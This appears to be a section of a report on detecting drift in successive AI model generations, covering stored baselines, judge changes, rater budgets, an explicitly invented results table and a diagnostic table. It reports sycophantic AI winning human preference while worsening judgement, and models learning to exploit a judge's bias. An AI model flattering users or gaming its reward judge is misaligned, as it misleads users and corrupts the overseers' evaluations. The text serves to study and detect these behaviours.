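Researchers can also ask raters separate questions about feeling understood and getting useful advice, which a single vote would merge. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with three systems and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

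A developer could ask raters "Which answer shows more skill?" and "Which answer would the person want if they knew everything about it?" Raters who like an answer may score it higher on both, so it is safer to give each question to a separate group. This method still relies on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more, even though such answers worsened their judgement. The question about intent can therefore go wrong for the same reason as the vote.

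### A programme for five generations

A programme that combines these methods has to begin before generation 1 is trained, because nobody can recover a deleted baseline. Renting the baseline from another company isn't enough, because access to it can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a repeat audit of four commercial models in which three were no longer available under the same name or by the same route. A rented judge can also change while keeping the same dated version name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the preferences of a dated GPT-4o judge strongly influenced the agents it was scoring in May 2026 but had no influence in any of eight runs in June, and attributes the change to an unannounced update.

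Suppose a new generation arrives every six months. The calendar could run as follows:

1. Before generation 1 trains, the developer stores generation 0, the judge and the reward model with all their settings, and freezes the questions. The panel labels the held-out pairs and the anchors.
2. In the first week after each new generation is ready, the stored judge scores its answers. Any new judge scores the same answers and the anchors. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the anchor alarm runs all year.
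3. In the second and third weeks, raters vote between the new model and the stored ones, without seeing names. The panel scores a mixture of new answers and stored anchor answers, without knowing which are old.
4. In the fourth week, raters label fresh pairs from the new model, and the developer tests the reward model on them before using it to train again.
5. Once a year, the developer replaces part of the panel and any outdated questions, with an overlap between old and new.

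In the budget, one label is one person's judgement of one item.

| Work | Items | Raters per item | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once: held-out pairs | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| Once: anchor answers | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Each generation: votes against generation 0 on current user prompts | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each generation: votes against generation 0 on tasks both can do | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each generation: votes against the predecessor | 500 | 1 | 500 |
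| Each generation: fresh pairs from the new model | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Each generation: 200 stored answers mixed with 200 new ones | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |

Each generation needs 5,200 labels, except generation 1, which needs 4,700 because its predecessor is generation 0. Five generations need 32,500 labels in total, which would cost at least $32,500 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label. If money runs short, the votes comparing each model with its predecessor should be cut first. With 500 votes, that comparison reliably detects only a lead of about 6 points, and the developer can still run it later if it has kept both models.

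### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented to show how the measurements work together. Generation 0 scored 70 out of 100 with the first judge. The developer switched to a new judge at generation 3 and kept the same reward model throughout.

| Measure (invented figures) | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the judge in use | 71 | 72 | 79 | 80 | 81 |
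| Score from the first judge | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| Judge in use minus first judge, on anchors | 0 | 0 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Votes won against predecessor | 53% | 52% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| Votes won against generation 0, current prompts | 53% | 55% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Votes won against generation 0 on intent, tasks both can do | 50% | 48% | 46% | 43% | 41% |
| Reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs (76% on held-out pairs) | 76% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 69% |
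| Stored answers that the panel accepts (70% at the start) | 70% | 69% | 71% | 69% | 70% |

The 7-point jump at generation 3 comes almost entirely from the new judge, which scores the anchors 6 points higher than the first judge did. Subtracting those 6 points leaves the same steady rise seen in the first judge's scores.

In the sixth row, people increasingly prefer generation 0's answers on tasks that both models can do, although the first five rows look like improvement. With 1,000 votes the margin of error is about 3 points, so generation 3's result is the first that chance can't easily explain. The later model's share never fell by more than 3 points in one generation, and every generation won the overall vote against its predecessor. The panel accepts about as many of the stored answers as it did at the start, so a change in the raters' standards probably doesn't explain the decline.

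The models most likely became more capable and drifted from human intent at the same time. The reward model is a likely cause of the drift, because it is 7 points less accurate on generation 5's pairs than on the held-out pairs, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. To rule out the possibility that generation 5's pairs are just harder, the developer runs the staleness test with a candidate reward model trained on the fresh pairs from generations 1 to 4. If the candidate gets 75% of generation 5's pairs right, the old reward model is out of date.

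The developer should then read the answers where the first judge preferred generation 5 and the raters preferred generation 0. If most of them make unsupported claims confidently, for example, then the judge over-rates that quality and the refreshed reward model has to penalise it. A few thousand votes comparing generation 0 with each of the stored copies of generations 1 and 2 would show how early the drift began. Training could then resume from a model that predates the drift.

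### From pattern to cause

The table lists the most likely cause of each of the other patterns, but several causes can operate at once, so the next check is worth running even when the explanation seems obvious.

| What moved | What stayed the same | Likeliest cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the judge in use | First judge's score, votes against generation 0 | The judge changed | Score the anchors with both judges |
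| First judge's score rose, votes against generation 0 fell | Panel's verdicts on stored answers | Models learned to exploit the judge's bias | Read the pairs on which judge and raters disagree |
| Overall votes for the new model rose, votes on intent fell | Panel's verdicts on stored answers | Ability is hiding drift | Vote between generation 0 and the stored middle generations |
| Votes against generation 0 fell | Votes against each predecessor, near 50% | Small steps added up | Set a single tolerance from generation 0 and find where the fall began |
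| New model loses to generation 0 | Each generation clearly beats its predecessor | Preferences form a cycle, or each vote rewards novelty | Split the votes by type of prompt and by rater |
| Reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs fell | Its accuracy on held-out pairs, agreement among raters | Staleness | Train a candidate on fresh labels |
| Reward model's accuracy and agreement among raters both fell | Its accuracy on held-out pairs | The pairs became harder to judge | Re-estimate the highest score a judge can reach |
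| Panel accepts fewer stored answers | Raters' choices between the same stored answers | Raters became harsher | Correct with frozen pairs and report both standards |
| Panel's choices between stored answers moved towards the new model's style | First judge's scores for those answers | People adapted to the models, as in Wei and colleagues' loop, or raters consulted a chatbot | Ask people who have rarely used chatbots, and check raters' use of AI |
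| Stored generation 0 scores differently when it answers again | First judge's scores for its old answers | The software or settings that run the model changed | Restore the recorded settings and repeat |
| Nothing | Every measure, including votes against generation 0 | No drift larger than the margins, or a test that can't see it | Add answers with known errors and count how many the raters and the judge catch |
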